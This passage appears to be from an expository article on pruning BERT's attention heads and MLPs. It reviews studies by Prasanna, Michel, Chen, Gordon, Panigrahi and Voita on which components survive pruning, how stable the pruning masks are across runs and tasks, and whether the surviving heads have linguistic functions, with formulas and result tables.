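The other weakness is that the scores can make two heads that do the same job both look expendable. Suppose the loss is $e^{-5(\xi_1+\xi_2)}$. With both heads on, each scores about 0.0002. Removing one raises the other's score to 0.034, about 150 times as high, but removing both at once raises the loss from almost nothing to 1. It therefore helps to prune in small steps and recompute the scores after each, though which of the two heads stays still depends on small accidents.

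### Pruning heads and MLPs together

Prasanna and colleagues extended the score to MLPs by taking the derivative with respect to the MLP's mask variable $\nu^{(l)}$. Their structured pruning works as follows:

1. Fine-tune BERT on the task with one random seed and record its score on the development set.
2. Run the development examples through the model and compute the importance scores of all remaining heads and MLPs in a single backward pass. Normalise the heads' scores within each layer.
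3. Switch off the 10% of heads with the lowest scores and the one MLP with the lowest score.
4. Measure the development score again. While it stays above 90% of the full model's, return to step 2.
5. When heads and MLPs can no longer go together, continue with heads alone, then with MLPs alone, under the same 90% limit.

The remaining weights keep their fine-tuned values. The procedure is greedy because it never switches a component back on, and it tests at most a few dozen masks. It finds one subnetwork that works for that run, but not necessarily the smallest or the only one.

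The stopping rule determines the score of a good subnetwork, so the score isn't a finding. Full BERT scored 0.84 on MNLI, 90% of that is 0.756, and the good subnetworks averaged 0.76. Their size is more informative. They mostly kept 50-70% of the model's weights, which is more than the word "subnetwork" may suggest. The surviving heads were mostly in the early and middle layers, and the surviving MLPs were more in the middle.

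To check the ranking, Prasanna and colleagues drew random subnetworks of the same size. Before retraining, these averaged 0.64 on MNLI and 0.69 on QNLI, where the good subnetworks reached 0.83. So the importance scores carry information about the fine-tuned model, though random subnetworks still do far better than always guessing the same class.

They also pruned heads and MLPs separately. When they pruned only heads, just 22% of the heads had to stay, and when they pruned only MLPs, half of the MLPs had to stay. When they pruned both, 49% of the heads and 75% of the MLPs stayed. Pruning both still gives the smallest model. MLPs hold two thirds of the weights in the layers, so pruning both leaves roughly 66% of those weights, compared with 74% for pruning only heads and 67% for pruning only MLPs.

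Prasanna and colleagues take this as a hint that heads and MLPs compensate for each other, so a model with fewer MLPs has to rely more on its heads. That may well be right, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. Heads and MLPs share one allowance of a 10% loss, so fewer of each could be removed even if their effects simply added up. A better test would remove a set of heads and a set of MLPs, both separately and together, and compare the combined loss with the sum of the two separate losses.

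### Choosing and testing on the same examples

Prasanna and colleagues use the development set to compute the importance scores, decide when to stop pruning and score the final subnetwork. They do this deliberately, because they want to know which parts of a fine-tuned model produce its answers on that particular set of examples. In most of machine learning this would be a mistake, because a mask fitted to a set of examples will look better on them than on new ones, but they don't expect their subnetworks to generalise to other data.

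This shows only that the surviving components are enough for this fine-tuned model to keep 90% of its score on these examples. It doesn't show that they would be enough on new sentences, and one shouldn't read the scores as estimates of accuracy. Michel and colleagues give some evidence that heads' importance carries over to other text. They compared the effects of removing single heads on MNLI's two development sets, the second of which has text from other genres. The effects correlated at above 0.5, which still allows for considerable differences between the sets.

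The arrangement helps in testing the linguistic hypothesis. All five runs of a task use the same development examples, so if they end with different masks, a different sample of sentences can't be the reason. And if the components best suited to these examples turn out not to be especially linguistic, evaluating on a fresh test set wouldn't rescue the hypothesis.

### Pruning single weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, regardless of which component they belong to, because a weight near zero passes on almost none of its input. Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, then repeatedly removed the smallest 10% of weights across all layers except the embeddings (the vectors for the vocabulary), stopping at the same 90% limit. They used the development set only to decide when to stop, since the size of the weights determined the order of removal. On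 seven of the nine tasks, this removed 10-15% more of the weights than structured pruning did.

The method is finer-grained, but it's much less useful for finding out what a task relies on. Every head and MLP lost roughly half of its weights, so pruning didn't single out a set of components whose functions one could look up. *Compressing BERT* (Gordon, Duh and Andrews, 2020) reports the same pattern. After 60% of the weights were removed, every head had lost between 55% and 65%. The study pruned each weight matrix by the same percentage, which guarantees that layers lose equal shares. But one matrix holds the weights of all 12 heads in a layer, so the procedure didn't force those heads to lose similar shares.

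Gordon and colleagues mainly studied pruning before fine-tuning. They removed weights from pretrained BERT, continued pretraining to let it recover, and then fine-tuned it on five GLUE tasks. Removing 30-40% of the weights made no difference, but scores declined beyond that. In a control experiment, they set the same weights to zero but let them change again during fine-tuning, which restored the model's full capacity. At 40-60% pruning, this model did no better than the pruned one, suggesting that the decline came from losing what pretraining had stored in the weights. From about 70%, the lack of capacity also lowered scores, mostly on the large datasets.

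Pruning reduced accuracy more on some tasks than on others. Gordon and colleagues estimate that pruning a further 30% of the weights lowers accuracy by about one point on QQP and ten on CoLA. At 80% pruning, CoLA accuracy was 69.1%, the same as labeling every sentence acceptable. This fits the idea that CoLA, the grammar task, relies most on pretraining, but CoLA also has by far the smallest training set of the five tasks, which leaves less data to make up the loss.

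### Lottery tickets with pretrained weights

The title of Prasanna and colleagues' paper refers to an idea from Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Researchers already knew that they could remove over 90% of the weights of some trained networks without loss. But if they trained the small network from the start, it usually did worse. Frankle and Carbin proposed that the starting values were the problem. Their hypothesis is that a network with random starting weights $\theta_0$ contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the whole when trained alone from those same values. Formally, if the full network needs $j$ training steps to reach its lowest validation loss and then has test accuracy $a$, there is a mask $m$ such that the subnetwork starting from $m\odot\theta_0$ needs $j'$ steps and has accuracy $a'$, with

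$$j'\le j,\qquad a'\ge a,\qquad \lVert m\rVert_0\ll|\theta|$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its mask entry, and $\lVert m\rVert_0$ is the number of weights kept. To find such a "winning ticket", one trains the network, removes the smallest weights, resets the others to their values in $\theta_0$ and trains again, usually over many rounds. On small image classifiers, Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets with 10-20% of the weights or fewer. With new random starting values, the same subnetworks learned more slowly and less well, which is why they are compared to lottery tickets with lucky numbers.

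For BERT, $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model, and only the small task classifier starts at random. A winning ticket is therefore a subset of the pretrained weights that is enough for learning the task, and it depends little on a lucky random initialization.

Michel and colleagues switched off heads in a finished model, which tests what that model uses. A lottery ticket experiment retrains the subnetwork, which may then solve the task in a different way. High scores after retraining therefore show what a part of BERT can learn, but not that full BERT relied on that part.

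In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) looked for subnetworks of BERT-base that perform well, called winning tickets. Each round fine-tuned the model, removed 10% of the remaining weights and reset the rest to their pretrained values. Seven rounds remove about half the weights, and 22 remove 90%. The table gives the smallest ticket found for each task except WNLI, next to two controls of the same size: a random mask on the pretrained weights, and the ticket's mask on random weights.

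| Task | Weights removed | Full BERT | Winning ticket | Random mask | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| MNLI | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| QNLI | 70% | 89.1 | 88.9 | 61.9 | 60.5 |
| SST-2 | 60% | 92.1 | 91.9 | 83.1 | 80.2 |
| RTE | 60% | 66.2 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.5 |
| CoLA | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| MRPC | 50% | 85.2 | 84.9 | 69.6 | 68.4 |
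| STS-B | 50% | 88.4 | 88.2 | 21.0 | 9.2 |

Both the choice of weights and their pretrained values matter, though for whole heads and MLPs, random choices come much closer after retraining. Chen and colleagues counted any result within one standard deviation of full BERT's as a match, so most of their tickets score slightly below it. A NeurIPS reviewer of *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) thought a margin made sense for language tasks but objected to keeping the name "winning ticket" for something looser than the original definition. If a ticket must score at least as high as full BERT, the share of weights that can be removed falls from 90% to 70% on QQP and from 50% to 40% on CoLA.

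### Which masks transfer

If a mask captured what a task needs, it should suit similar tasks better than dissimilar ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by using one task to find a mask that removes 70% of the weights, then training the remaining subnetwork on another task. They used eleven source tasks: the nine from GLUE, the question-answering dataset SQuAD, and BERT's own pretraining task of predicting hidden words. Most masks did worse on a new task than that task's own mask, although the gaps were often small. The size of the source task's training set seemed to predict how well a mask transferred, but similarity between the tasks didn't. The MNLI mask matched the target task's own mask on four other tasks, while the MRPC mask did so on one.

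The mask from the pretraining task did at least as well as each task's own mask. The most striking case is CoLA, a grammar task on which full BERT scores 54.5. With 70% of the weights removed, CoLA's own mask scored 39.4 and the pretraining mask 46.7. The amount of data explains only part of this difference, because the pretraining mask still scored 44.2 when it was made with no more examples than CoLA has. Pruning for word prediction therefore kept a better set of weights for CoLA than pruning for CoLA itself did, so it's hard to see how the CoLA mask could be a good guide to what the task requires.

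Gordon and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly alters the order of the weights by size, and that it changed fewer than 6% of the choices about which weights to prune. A magnitude mask made after fine-tuning therefore mostly reflects pretraining, with small changes from the task. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that the masks for different downstream tasks shared more than 90% of their pruned weights. Yet these masks transferred poorly, while the pretraining mask, which overlapped least with the others, transferred best. The overlap between masks may therefore be a poor guide to whether they share functions.

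### Locating what fine-tuning changed

All these methods set the discarded parts to zero, which removes what they learned in pretraining along with what they learned from the task. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, kept the two apart with a method they call grafting. It combines two copies of a model, one pretrained ($\theta_{\text{pre}}$) and one fine-tuned ($\theta_{\text{ft}}$):

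$$\bar\theta(\gamma)=\gamma\odot\theta_{\text{ft}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{pre}}$$

The combined model uses a weight's fine-tuned value where the mask $\gamma$ is 1 and its pretrained value everywhere else. The search for $\gamma$ starts with the weights that changed most during fine-tuning and adjusts the selection by gradient descent to lower the task's loss. The weights are not retrained afterwards.

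Panigrahi and colleagues tested this mainly on RoBERTa-base, a later model with nearly the same design as BERT. Fewer than 8,500 fine-tuned values, or 0.01% of the parameters, recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The grafted model scored 92.4% on SST-2, compared with 92.3% for the fine-tuned model, and 78.0% on MNLI, compared with 81.8%. Zeroing the parameters outside the subnetwork does far more damage. Without retraining, even a subnetwork with 90% of the parameters failed to do the task. When they trained one model on several tasks, the regions for different tasks were almost disjoint, and those for more similar tasks tended to overlap more. This is closer to what a map of skills should look like than anything magnitude pruning produced.

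The result depends on the training method. It held with plain stochastic gradient descent, but with AdamW, the optimiser Chen and colleagues used for BERT, it held only when Panigrahi and colleagues added a penalty on how far the weights move. So the training method may create the compact location, and the task may not require it. Panigrahi and colleagues' 13 tasks also didn't include CoLA.

Grafting also can't identify the linguistic functions a task uses, because it locates only the changes that fine-tuning made. If a model learned in pretraining to link verbs to their objects, and a GLUE task relies on that, the relevant weights could keep their pretrained values and lie outside the grafted region.

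## Do the same components survive when the run or the task changes?

If a task needs linguistic knowledge that pretraining stored in particular components, pruning should keep those components whatever the random seed. Prasanna and colleagues tested this by comparing the good subnetworks from five runs per task, and found little consistency in which components survived.

### Agreement between runs

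Counting agreements directly would make the masks look more stable than they are. Leaving out WNLI, the good subnetworks keep 67 to 95 of the 144 heads on average, depending on the task, and two masks of that size agree about many heads by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. Researchers normally use it when several raters sort the same items into categories. Here the runs are the raters, the heads are the items, and the categories are "kept" and "pruned". If $n_i$ of the five runs keep head $i$, the share of pairs of runs that agree about that head is

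$$P_i=\frac{n_i(n_i-1)+(5-n_i)(4-n_i)}{20}$$

Let $\bar P$ be the average of $P_i$ over all heads, and $p$ the overall share of heads that the runs keep. Two random masks would agree about a head with probability $P_e=p^2+(1-p)^2$, and kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Identical masks have a kappa of 1, and random masks have a kappa of about 0. Prasanna and colleagues found kappas from 0.15 to 0.32. If each run keeps 60% of the heads, chance agreement is $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, and these kappas mean that two runs agree on about 59% to 67% of the heads. That is about 85 to 97 heads, compared with 75 by chance.

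The paper's appendix lists how often each head survived, which shows what such a kappa looks like. The table counts heads by how often they survived for STS-B, where the runs kept 53% of heads on average. The last column gives the counts expected if each run had kept 53% at random.

| Runs that kept the head | Heads on STS-B | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 6 |
| 4 | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 30 | 48 |
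| 2 | 27 | 42 |
| 1 | 32 | 18 |
| 0 | 9 | 3 |

These counts give a kappa of 0.22. The masks are clearly not random, since far more heads survive in every run or in none than expected by chance. But 111 of the 144 heads survive in some runs and not in others.

Prasanna and colleagues also report that Cochran's Q test did not show the five masks to be significantly similar. This is weak evidence about whether the masks overlap, because the test compares only the proportion of heads each run keeps. Its null hypothesis is that the proportions are equal, so a significant result means that they differ. The test would find no difference between two runs that each kept 72 heads, even if they had none in common. Kappa is better evidence because it compares the masks head by head.

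On RTE, even the number of surviving heads is unstable, averaging 74 with a standard deviation of 36. The stopping rule probably contributes, because full BERT scored only 0.63 on RTE and pruning could continue until the score fell to about 0.57. Always giving the same answer scores 0.53, so a subnetwork can pass by doing only slightly better than that, and many different subnetworks may do so.

### Why the masks differ

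Prasanna and colleagues attribute the instability to the importance scores. At the first pruning step on CoLA, for example, most heads have similarly low scores, so pruning could remove any of them with about equal success. Small differences between runs then determine which heads the procedure prunes first. It recomputes the scores after every step, so these early choices can also affect later ones.

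The fine-tuned models themselves may differ too. Prasanna and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT models fine-tuned with different seeds had similar test scores but generalised very differently. In an early version of the paper, they suggested that BERT might have several comparably good ways of solving RTE. If so, each run could depend on specific components, but those components could differ between runs.

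The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every new mask came from a newly fine-tuned model. Pruning one fine-tuned model several times, with a different sample of examples each time, would help separate them. If the masks still varied as much, the cause would be the pruning procedure rather than differences in how the models solve the task.

### Super-survivors

A low kappa is also compatible with a task needing a fixed set of heads, because kappa averages over all heads and the prediction is only about the ones the task needs. If STS-B required 20 particular heads plus any 57 of the others, all 20 would survive every run, but the random choice of the rest would bring kappa down to 0.14, which is lower than the actual value.

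Super-survivors are the heads and MLPs that survive in all five runs for a task. The number of super-survivor heads ranges from 11 on RTE to 40 on MNLI, excluding WNLI, which has none. The number of super-survivor MLPs ranges from one on STS-B to nine on CoLA.

Some of these components are super-survivors by chance. On MNLI, where the average run keeps 95 heads, random pruning would produce about 18 super-survivor heads. On STS-B it would produce about 6 of the 24. Linguistic knowledge is only one possible explanation for the rest. The super-survivor heads' attention patterns are not noticeably more linguistic than those of other heads, and on most tasks other components do nearly as well after retraining.

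### Overlap between tasks

If subnetworks reflect what a task requires, similar tasks should share more components. MRPC and QQP both test whether two texts mean the same thing, yet their good subnetworks share 52 heads on average, while those for MRPC and MNLI share 64. Prasanna and colleagues conclude that the overlaps don't seem to depend on the type of task.

The raw counts are misleading, though, because larger subnetworks share more heads by chance. Two random subsets of $a$ and $b$ heads out of 144 share $ab/144$ heads on average. MNLI keeps 95 heads and QQP only 78, which explains most of the difference. The table shows the overlap this formula gives for the average sizes in the paper, for whole subnetworks and then for super-survivor heads only.

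| Tasks | Heads shared | By chance | Super-survivors shared | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC and QQP | 52.2 | 48.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| MRPC and MNLI | 64.4 | 59.0 | 17 | 7.8 |
| QQP and MNLI | 54.6 | 51.6 | 11 | 6.4 |
| MRPC and STS-B | 54.2 | 47.7 | 13 | 4.7 |
| MNLI and RTE | 55.0 | 48.8 | 7 | 3.1 |
| CoLA and MNLI | 62.4 | 60.8 | 10 | 9.4 |
| CoLA and SST-2 | 49.6 | 42.9 | 6 | 4.5 |
| SST-2 and QNLI | 40.2 | 39.6 | 5 | 4.1 |

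MRPC and QQP, the two paraphrase tasks, share on average 3.7 more heads than expected by chance, and MRPC and MNLI share 5.4 more. Random variation alone would shift each average by more than one head, so the two pairs do not clearly differ. The paraphrase tasks still show no special overlap, which is the result that matters for the hypothesis.

Excluding WNLI, all 28 pairs of tasks share more heads than chance predicts, but only about four more on average. The chance figures are approximate because subnetwork size varies from run to run, especially on RTE and CoLA. Prasanna and colleagues also noted that the overlaps exceed chance. Their example is that MRPC and QNLI share over half of their subnetworks, but random subsets of the same sizes would also share over half.

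The super-survivors suggest that the type of task may matter after all, at least in whether it gives BERT one sentence or two. CoLA and SST-2 give it one, and the other six tasks give it two. Summed over all pairs of two-sentence tasks, the number of shared super-survivor heads is 150, compared with 70 expected by chance. For pairs that include CoLA or SST-2, the total is 83, compared with 62 expected by chance. A plausible reason is that two-sentence tasks all benefit from heads that compare the sentences, such as the two that Kovaleva and colleagues found on STS-B and RTE, which attended to words occurring in both sentences. This is a rough pattern in eight tasks, and the task pairs aren't independent of each other. But if the explanation is right, the two-sentence tasks share a need to match words across sentences, which takes little grammar.

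Changing the seed changes the STS-B mask nearly as much as switching to another two-sentence task does. Two STS-B runs with different seeds share 49 heads on average, 8 more than chance. With the same seed, STS-B shares 5 to 7 more heads than chance with each of the other two-sentence tasks, but only 0.5 more with SST-2. Much of the stable part of the STS-B subnetwork is therefore not specific to STS-B.

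Ten of the 144 heads survive in at least seven of the nine tasks on average, and random pruning would be unlikely to produce even one such head. The early version of the paper discussed whether such components hold linguistic information that all the tasks need. They might, but they could equally do routine processing that any task needs. Bhaskar and colleagues later studied nine heads that recurred in every good subnetwork they found.

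### A different way of scoring heads

Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, found that the important heads in BERT were strongly correlated across similar tasks. Differences in method could explain most of the apparent contradiction between the two studies, although both used gradients to rank BERT's heads and found that removing the low-ranked ones hurt performance little.

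The importance score in the pruning study uses the derivative at a single point, where every head is fully on. Hao and colleagues instead scale the attention weights up from zero to their actual values and add up the derivatives along the way. If $F(A)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer when its attention weights are $A$, the attribution for head $h$ is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A)=A_h\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha$$

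This gives one number for each pair of tokens. A head's importance is its largest attribution on an example, averaged over examples.

The difference matters when heads duplicate each other. Take the earlier example of two heads that do the same job, with a loss of $e^{-5(\xi_1+\xi_2)}$. With both on, each head's derivative has a size of only about 0.0002, so both look expendable. If one scales both mask variables up from zero together and adds up the derivatives, each head gets

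$$\int_0^1 5e^{-10\alpha}\,d\alpha\approx 0.5$$

which is half of the total drop in the loss. Both copies now count as important, and they should do so in every run. Duplicated functions would therefore make the pruning masks unstable without disturbing these scores much.

The studies also differ in whether they compare scores or masks. A few heads with very large scores can make the correlation between scores high, but every surviving head counts equally in a mask. Suppose that ten heads score about 1 on two tasks, while the other 134 score about 0, with small random differences (a standard deviation of 0.05). The correlation between the two sets of scores is then about 0.96. If we keep the top 72 heads for each task, both masks include the ten important heads, but the other 62 heads in each mask are effectively random, so kappa is only 0.07.

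So both results could be true of the same model if a small number of heads matter consistently and the rest are close to interchangeable. Computing both kinds of score on the same fine-tuned models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method. Even if the attribution scores proved stable, they would show only that similar tasks rely on the same heads, not that those heads process grammar.

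### What stability can and can't show

Magnitude pruning is a useful comparison because its masks hardly change across seeds or tasks. Anna Rogers reports this in The Gradient and explains that the size of the pretrained weights largely determines the masks. Prasanna and colleagues report that individual heads on STS-B keep between 37% and 57% of their weights, and that the share for a given head typically varies by about two percentage points between runs.

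Those figures alone don't show that the same weights survive, because a head could keep a different half of its weights each time. The evidence that the same ones survive is that Gordon and colleagues found fine-tuning hardly changes which weights are smallest.

This stability is not evidence of linguistic content, because the pruning criterion may depend little on the task. If the pretrained weights determine nearly all of the mask in advance, magnitude pruning would produce much the same mask even for a task unrelated to grammar.

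Unstable masks are just as hard to interpret if several heads encode the same knowledge. Suppose three heads all link verbs to their objects, a task requires exactly one of them, and each run keeps one at random. Kappa for these heads is then 0 in expectation, and each has a 1 in 243 chance of being a super-survivor. Yet the task depends on a head that links verbs to objects in every run.

In The Gradient, Rogers argues that the good subnetworks would have been stable if BERT's performance came from linguistic knowledge held uniquely in specific components. The argument is sound for knowledge held in only one place, provided that the importance scores can identify the components that matter. It counts against the idea that each task needs its own irreplaceable heads, but BERT may still use grammatical knowledge that it stores in several places.

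Checking whether each function survives, rather than each head, could account for redundancy, but the test would be weak with subnetworks this large. If a run keeps 60% of the heads at random, at least one of three verb-object heads survives 94% of the time, so finding one in nearly every run would prove little. Switching off all three at once would be more informative, because none would remain to make up for the loss of the others.

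## Do the heads that survive have linguistic functions?

More heads survive pruning in all five runs for a task than expected by chance. If these super-survivors last because they handle grammar, they should handle more of it than BERT's other heads, but Prasanna and colleagues found almost no difference between the two groups. A year earlier, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) had pruned a translation model in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* and found that the heads with recognisable roles were pruned last. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured function differently and only one let the remaining heads adapt.

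### Sorting attention maps by shape

Prasanna and colleagues classified attention maps by the five shapes that Kovaleva and colleagues had described. They call this measure cruder but more reliable than probes. Like Kovaleva and colleagues, they treated the share of heterogeneous maps, which have no fixed shape, as an upper bound on the non-trivial linguistic information in a group of heads.

They trained a small image classifier on the 400 maps that Kovaleva and colleagues had labelled by hand. Its average F1 score on labelled maps was 0.81. They then ran it on maps from 100 development examples for each task, using all five fine-tuned models.

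Raw attention maps have a weakness, which Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, had just pointed out. A head's output for token $i$ is a weighted sum:

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on token $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is that token's vector after the head has transformed it. An attention map shows only $\alpha_{ij}$, but a token with a high weight still contributes little if $f(x_j)$ is very short. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore use norm-weighted attention, which measures a token's contribution by the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$.

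Here is an invented example, in which a head updates the word "apple" in "she ate an apple".

| Token attended to | Attention weight | Length of transformed vector | Norm-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| "ate" | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| "an" | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

In the raw map, this head seems to attend mainly to the separator. Norm-weighting shows that most of its output comes from the verb.

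Kobayashi and colleagues examined pretrained BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia and found that the lengths of the transformed vectors matter. In the head with the most variation, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The more attention a separator token received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of -0.69, compared with -0.06 for ordinary tokens). The short vectors mostly cancel out the large attention weights, so separators contribute little. This supports the suggestion by Clark and colleagues that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, though they had similar attention weights.

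Prasanna and colleagues ran their test on both kinds of map. For the norm-weighted maps, they labelled 600 more examples and trained a second classifier, which reached an F1 score of 0.74.

In the raw maps, super-survivors had considerably more block and vertical patterns than BERT's heads as a whole. Norm-weighting reduced the attention to special tokens, so many maps that had looked vertical plus diagonal now looked only diagonal. Block maps also became less common, and Prasanna and colleagues suspect that the classifier now labelled the missing ones as heterogeneous. On three tasks, the super-survivors still had many vertical patterns. The mix of patterns was much the same before and after fine-tuning.

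Super-survivors were not clearly more likely than other heads to have heterogeneous attention patterns. The correlation between being a super-survivor and having a heterogeneous pattern was 0.015 for raw attention maps and 0.025 for norm-weighted maps.

### How much a correlation near zero rules out

To see how small these correlations are, let $s$ be the share of heads that are super-survivors and $h$ the share with heterogeneous maps. If both are yes-or-no labels, a correlation of $r$ means that the heterogeneous share is higher among super-survivors than among the other heads by

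$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{s(1-s)}}$$

On STS-B, 24 of the 144 heads are super-survivors. If half of all heads have heterogeneous maps, correlations of 0.015 and 0.025 correspond to differences of about 2 and 3 percentage points.

Classifier errors shrink the measured correlation. If the errors don't depend on whether a head is a super-survivor, the measured correlation is the true one multiplied by the correlation between the classifier's labels and the correct ones. Suppose that half the maps are heterogeneous and that the classifiers label 81% and 74% of maps correctly, treating the F1 scores as accuracies. The multipliers are then 0.62 and 0.48, and the true correlations would be 0.024 and 0.052. These are still small, so classifier errors can't explain why we don't see a strong tendency for heterogeneous heads to be super-survivors.

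A modest preference for heads with linguistic functions is harder to rule out. With 144 heads, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.08 in either direction. Pooling the tasks reduces this noise, but by less than if the tasks were independent, because the same heads recur. The super-survivors that survived by chance also dilute any difference between the groups.

It is also somewhat unclear which heads the comparison covers. The main text of the pruning paper defines super-survivors separately for each task, but the appendix on attention patterns describes them as the components that survived across GLUE tasks, which would be a different and probably smaller set.

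A larger problem is that heterogeneous maps may be the wrong thing to count, since diagonal heads can also link related words. In the English text that Voita and colleagues used, a rule that always picks the most common relative position finds the noun that an adjective modifies 72% of the time in one collection and 80% in another. A head that always attends to the next word has a diagonal map and, on a strict definition, no linguistic function. It still links most adjectives to their nouns, and later layers could use those links. Prasanna and colleagues note that many of the important heads have diagonal maps and say that this seems redundant, but it might not be redundant for a task that depends on phrases such as "dull film".

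A more direct test would score the surviving heads on grammar itself. Clark and colleagues' table of grammatical relations lists nine heads. If 24 of BERT's 144 heads are super-survivors, we would expect one or two of the nine to be among them by chance. Five or more would be good evidence that pruning is more likely to keep grammatical heads, since that many would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Fine-tuning leaves these functions mostly intact, so the nine heads should still be worth looking for in a fine-tuned model.

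### Whether attention weights explain anything

The pattern test also assumes that a head's attention map reflects what the head contributes, which researchers were disputing at the time. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text models with a single attention layer. They found that the words with the most attention were often not the ones that mattered most by other measures, such as how much deleting a word changed the prediction. They could also replace the attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction.

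Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, challenged the assumptions behind these experiments. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they argued that the substitute weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, so attention may still explain predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took an intermediate view. In their text classifiers, higher attention weights correlated in some ways with greater effects on the prediction, but gradients were often better for ranking the weights by their effect.

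The dispute affects only the half of the pattern test that labels the heads. Prasanna and colleagues selected the important heads by gradients, which doesn't assume that attention weights reveal importance, but they labelled what those heads do entirely from the attention maps. If quite different maps could serve a task equally well, the shape of a surviving head's map is weak evidence of why the head survived. Norm-weighting helps because it measures how much each token adds to the output, but a long vector added by a token may still carry information that no later layer uses.

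### A translation model that kept its specialised heads

Voita and colleagues studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French. Each model has an encoder, which processes the English sentence much as BERT does, and a decoder, which generates the translation. The encoder has six layers of eight heads, 48 in all. Unlike BERT, these models had no pretraining and learned only from pairs of translated sentences.

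They assigned roles by numerical criteria. A head was positional if its strongest attention went to the same relative position, in practice the previous or next token, at least 90% of the time. It was syntactic if it found subjects, objects, adjectives or adverbs at least 10% more accurately than the best fixed-position rule. Relations with objects gave the clearest results. On film subtitles, one head found the verb of an object 84% of the time, compared with 46% for the rule. The heads had little or no advantage over the rule for adjectives.

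Each model also had one head in its first layer that attended to rare words. In the subtitle model, this head picked the rarest token 66% of the time in sentences that contained a fairly uncommon word.

To remove heads, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$ and trained the model to close as many gates as it could. The number of open gates changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. They therefore drew each gate at random from a distribution over the range from 0 to 1, with a learned parameter $\phi_i$ that sets how likely the gate is to be exactly 0. The training loss becomes

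$$L=L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_{i}\big(1-P(g_i=0\mid\phi_i)\big)$$

The sum is the expected number of heads that are still on, and a larger $\lambda$ removes more of them. Voita and colleagues started from a trained translation model and trained the gates together with the rest of the encoder. They kept the decoder fixed so that it couldn't take over the work of the heads they removed. By the end of training, nearly every gate was fully open or fully closed.

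Removing most of the encoder heads barely reduced translation quality, as measured by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. On the WMT data, a standard collection for translation research, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU by 0.15. On subtitles, which have shorter sentences, removing 44 heads lowered it by 0.25.

They also pruned the heads in the decoder, including those that link it to the encoder. The whole model has 144 heads, the same number as BERT-base. The table shows the results for English-to-Russian translation. The last column gives the score of a model trained from the start with the reduced set of heads.

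| Data | Encoder heads | Decoder heads | Linking heads | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, trained at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 48 | 48 | 48 | 29.6 (full model) | |
| WMT | 14 | 31 | 30 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| WMT | 12 | 21 | 25 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| WMT | 8 | 13 | 15 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| WMT | 5 | 9 | 12 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles | 48 | 48 | 48 | 32.4 (full model) | |
| Subtitles | 27 | 31 | 46 | 32.24 | 32.23 |
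| Subtitles | 13 | 17 | 31 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| Subtitles | 6 | 9 | 13 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

On subtitles, a model pruned to 28 of its 144 heads did nearly as well as the full model. Small models did worse when they were trained with few heads from the start than when they were pruned from larger ones. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn the important roles when training starts with only a few.

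Voita and colleagues then looked at what the remaining encoder heads did in the subtitle model. With 17 of 48 heads left, every role they had identified was still present. Redundancy could explain part of this. If three heads track the same relation, a random choice of 17 heads would include at least one of them 74% of the time. But a single head had the rare-word role, and it would survive random pruning only 35% of the time. They also report that specialised heads in general were pruned last.

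When still fewer heads remained, those that had been positional also began to track grammatical relations, so one head performed functions previously split among several.

### Why the two studies may disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how the two studies label heads. Voita and colleagues count a head that always attends to the next word as specialised, and such heads were among the most important in their models. Prasanna and colleagues also found many diagonal heads among the survivors, but counted them as non-linguistic. Both studies therefore found that positional heads matter. They differ over syntactic heads. Voita and colleagues identified these by their accuracy on grammatical relations, while Prasanna and colleagues could only look for them by the shapes of attention maps.

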